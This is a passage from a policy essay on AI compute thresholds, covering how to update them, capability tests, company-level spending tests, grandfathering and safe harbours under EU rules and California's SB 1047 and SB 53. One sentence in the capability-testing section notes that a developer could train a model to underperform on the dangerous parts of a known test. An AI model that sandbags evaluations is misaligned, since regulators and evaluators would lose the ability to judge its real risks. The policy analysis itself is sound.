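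It is probably better to divide the work between legislature and agency by subject. The legislature should decide whether the threshold follows the frontier or a fixed level of danger, because no expert can make that choice for it. After that, setting the yearly number and deciding whether a grading model's operations count are mostly matters of measurement, which an agency handles better.

### Replacing compute as the test

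Some critics think no updating procedure can make compute thresholds work. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes a dilemma in which raising the threshold spares small companies but misses small models that can do what only large ones could a year or two earlier.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes the case Sara Hooker made while working there, stresses that compute is only loosely related to ability, and ability only loosely to risk. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which performs worse than Llama-3 8B despite having about 22 times as many parameters. By the usual formula, however, Falcon took only about five times as much compute, because it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. Llama also came out later and benefited from better data and methods.

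Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to be a good first filter. Arnold and Bernardo add that, for any given amount of inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. That holds reasonably well among models of the same generation, but it is a weaker defence of a threshold that has stayed the same since 2023.

Testing capabilities directly would avoid the dispute over rollouts, because it wouldn't matter how the developer produced the model. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. California came close to combining compute and capability tests in May 2024, when SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have kept up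 with better algorithms without an amendment.

Capability tests, though, give less legal certainty than compute. A developer can only run them reliably once the model exists, so it can't know in advance whether the law will cover a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also notes that there is no standard testing method, that evaluators can reach different results, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on the dangerous parts of a known test.

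Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies instead of models. The law might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. They argue that the definition of training compute will only get harder to administer. Regulators would have to decide whether to count work repeated after a failed run restarts from an earlier checkpoint, whether to count what a model learns from its users after release, and whether to regulate a small model built on a design that a regulated model discovered.

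A spending test would make most of these questions unnecessary. The bill for chips includes pre-training, rollouts, discarded data and failed experiments, and a company knows its budget long before it knows the exact size of its next model. The test could also include the compute used to answer customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no current threshold attaches any duty to that compute. The test would also cover a company that does heavy RL on somebody else's open model, even though such a company can fall outside California's definition of a frontier developer.

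A threshold based on a company's AI research spending has two weaknesses. It would miss a company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as algorithms improve. The spending figure would also need updating, and companies would dispute what counts as AI research or move work to affiliates. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds to company-level ones for now. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the better case, for company-level thresholds, when duties concern a whole organisation, such as security and whistleblower protection. Regulators still need information about the model itself to decide which models need testing. California already combines model-level and company-level criteria by adding a revenue test for its heavier duties.

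### Ways to ease the conflict

With a fixed review date, developers know when the threshold might change. This works best if the agency has to publish a decision even when it changes nothing. The interval between reviews matters because compute grows about 2.2-fold in six months, fivefold in a year and 25-fold in two. A law could also set rising thresholds in advance. But if compute grows anywhere from fourfold to sixfold a year, the right threshold in two years could be anywhere from 16 to 36 times today's, so the agency would still have to correct the schedule every year.

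Advance notice matters when a revision lowers the threshold or counts more compute. Nine months' notice would protect even the longest sensible training run from a rule change partway through. Some models that the revision would cover would stay outside the rules during that time, but in the EU the Commission could designate a dangerous model without waiting for the notice period to end.

Grandfathering, which exempts existing models from a new rule, protects developers who relied on the old one. A full exemption goes too far, because a model doesn't become safer with age. It would also tempt companies to keep adding RL to an exempt model instead of training a new one. A more reasonable rule would excuse old models from training-stage duties, keep the duties on security and incidents, and end the exemption once the developer adds a set share of new compute. Arnold and Bernardo similarly suggest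 that a regulator could release a model from rules that already cover it if the model has fallen out of use, or has contributed to no serious risk after months on the market.

Publishing worked examples is the easiest way to clarify the counting rules, and perhaps the most neglected. The Commission's guidelines leave unclear whether compute used to grade rollouts counts. In *Thomson*, the developer set aside 32 Nvidia B200 chips to score rollouts during each stage of RL, and included them in its total under the Commission's hardware method. Another developer could read the same guidelines and leave them out. An official example of a few pages, covering a model's pre-training, rollouts, discarded attempts and grading, would settle this.

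A safe harbour goes further by protecting developers who follow the published method in good faith from fines, even if a court later prefers another count. They would still have to meet the duties from then on. The protection should depend on good records, so that a company can't claim it after deliberately leaving out its rollouts. It should also expire when the method changes, with enough notice for training runs already under way.

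The reliability of a safe harbour also depends on who grants it. The Commission can largely create one through its own guidelines, because it alone enforces the EU's rules for these models. In California, the Attorney General enforces SB 53 and the courts decide what it means, and neither has to follow advice from the Department of Technology. A reliable safe harbour there would have to be written into the statute.
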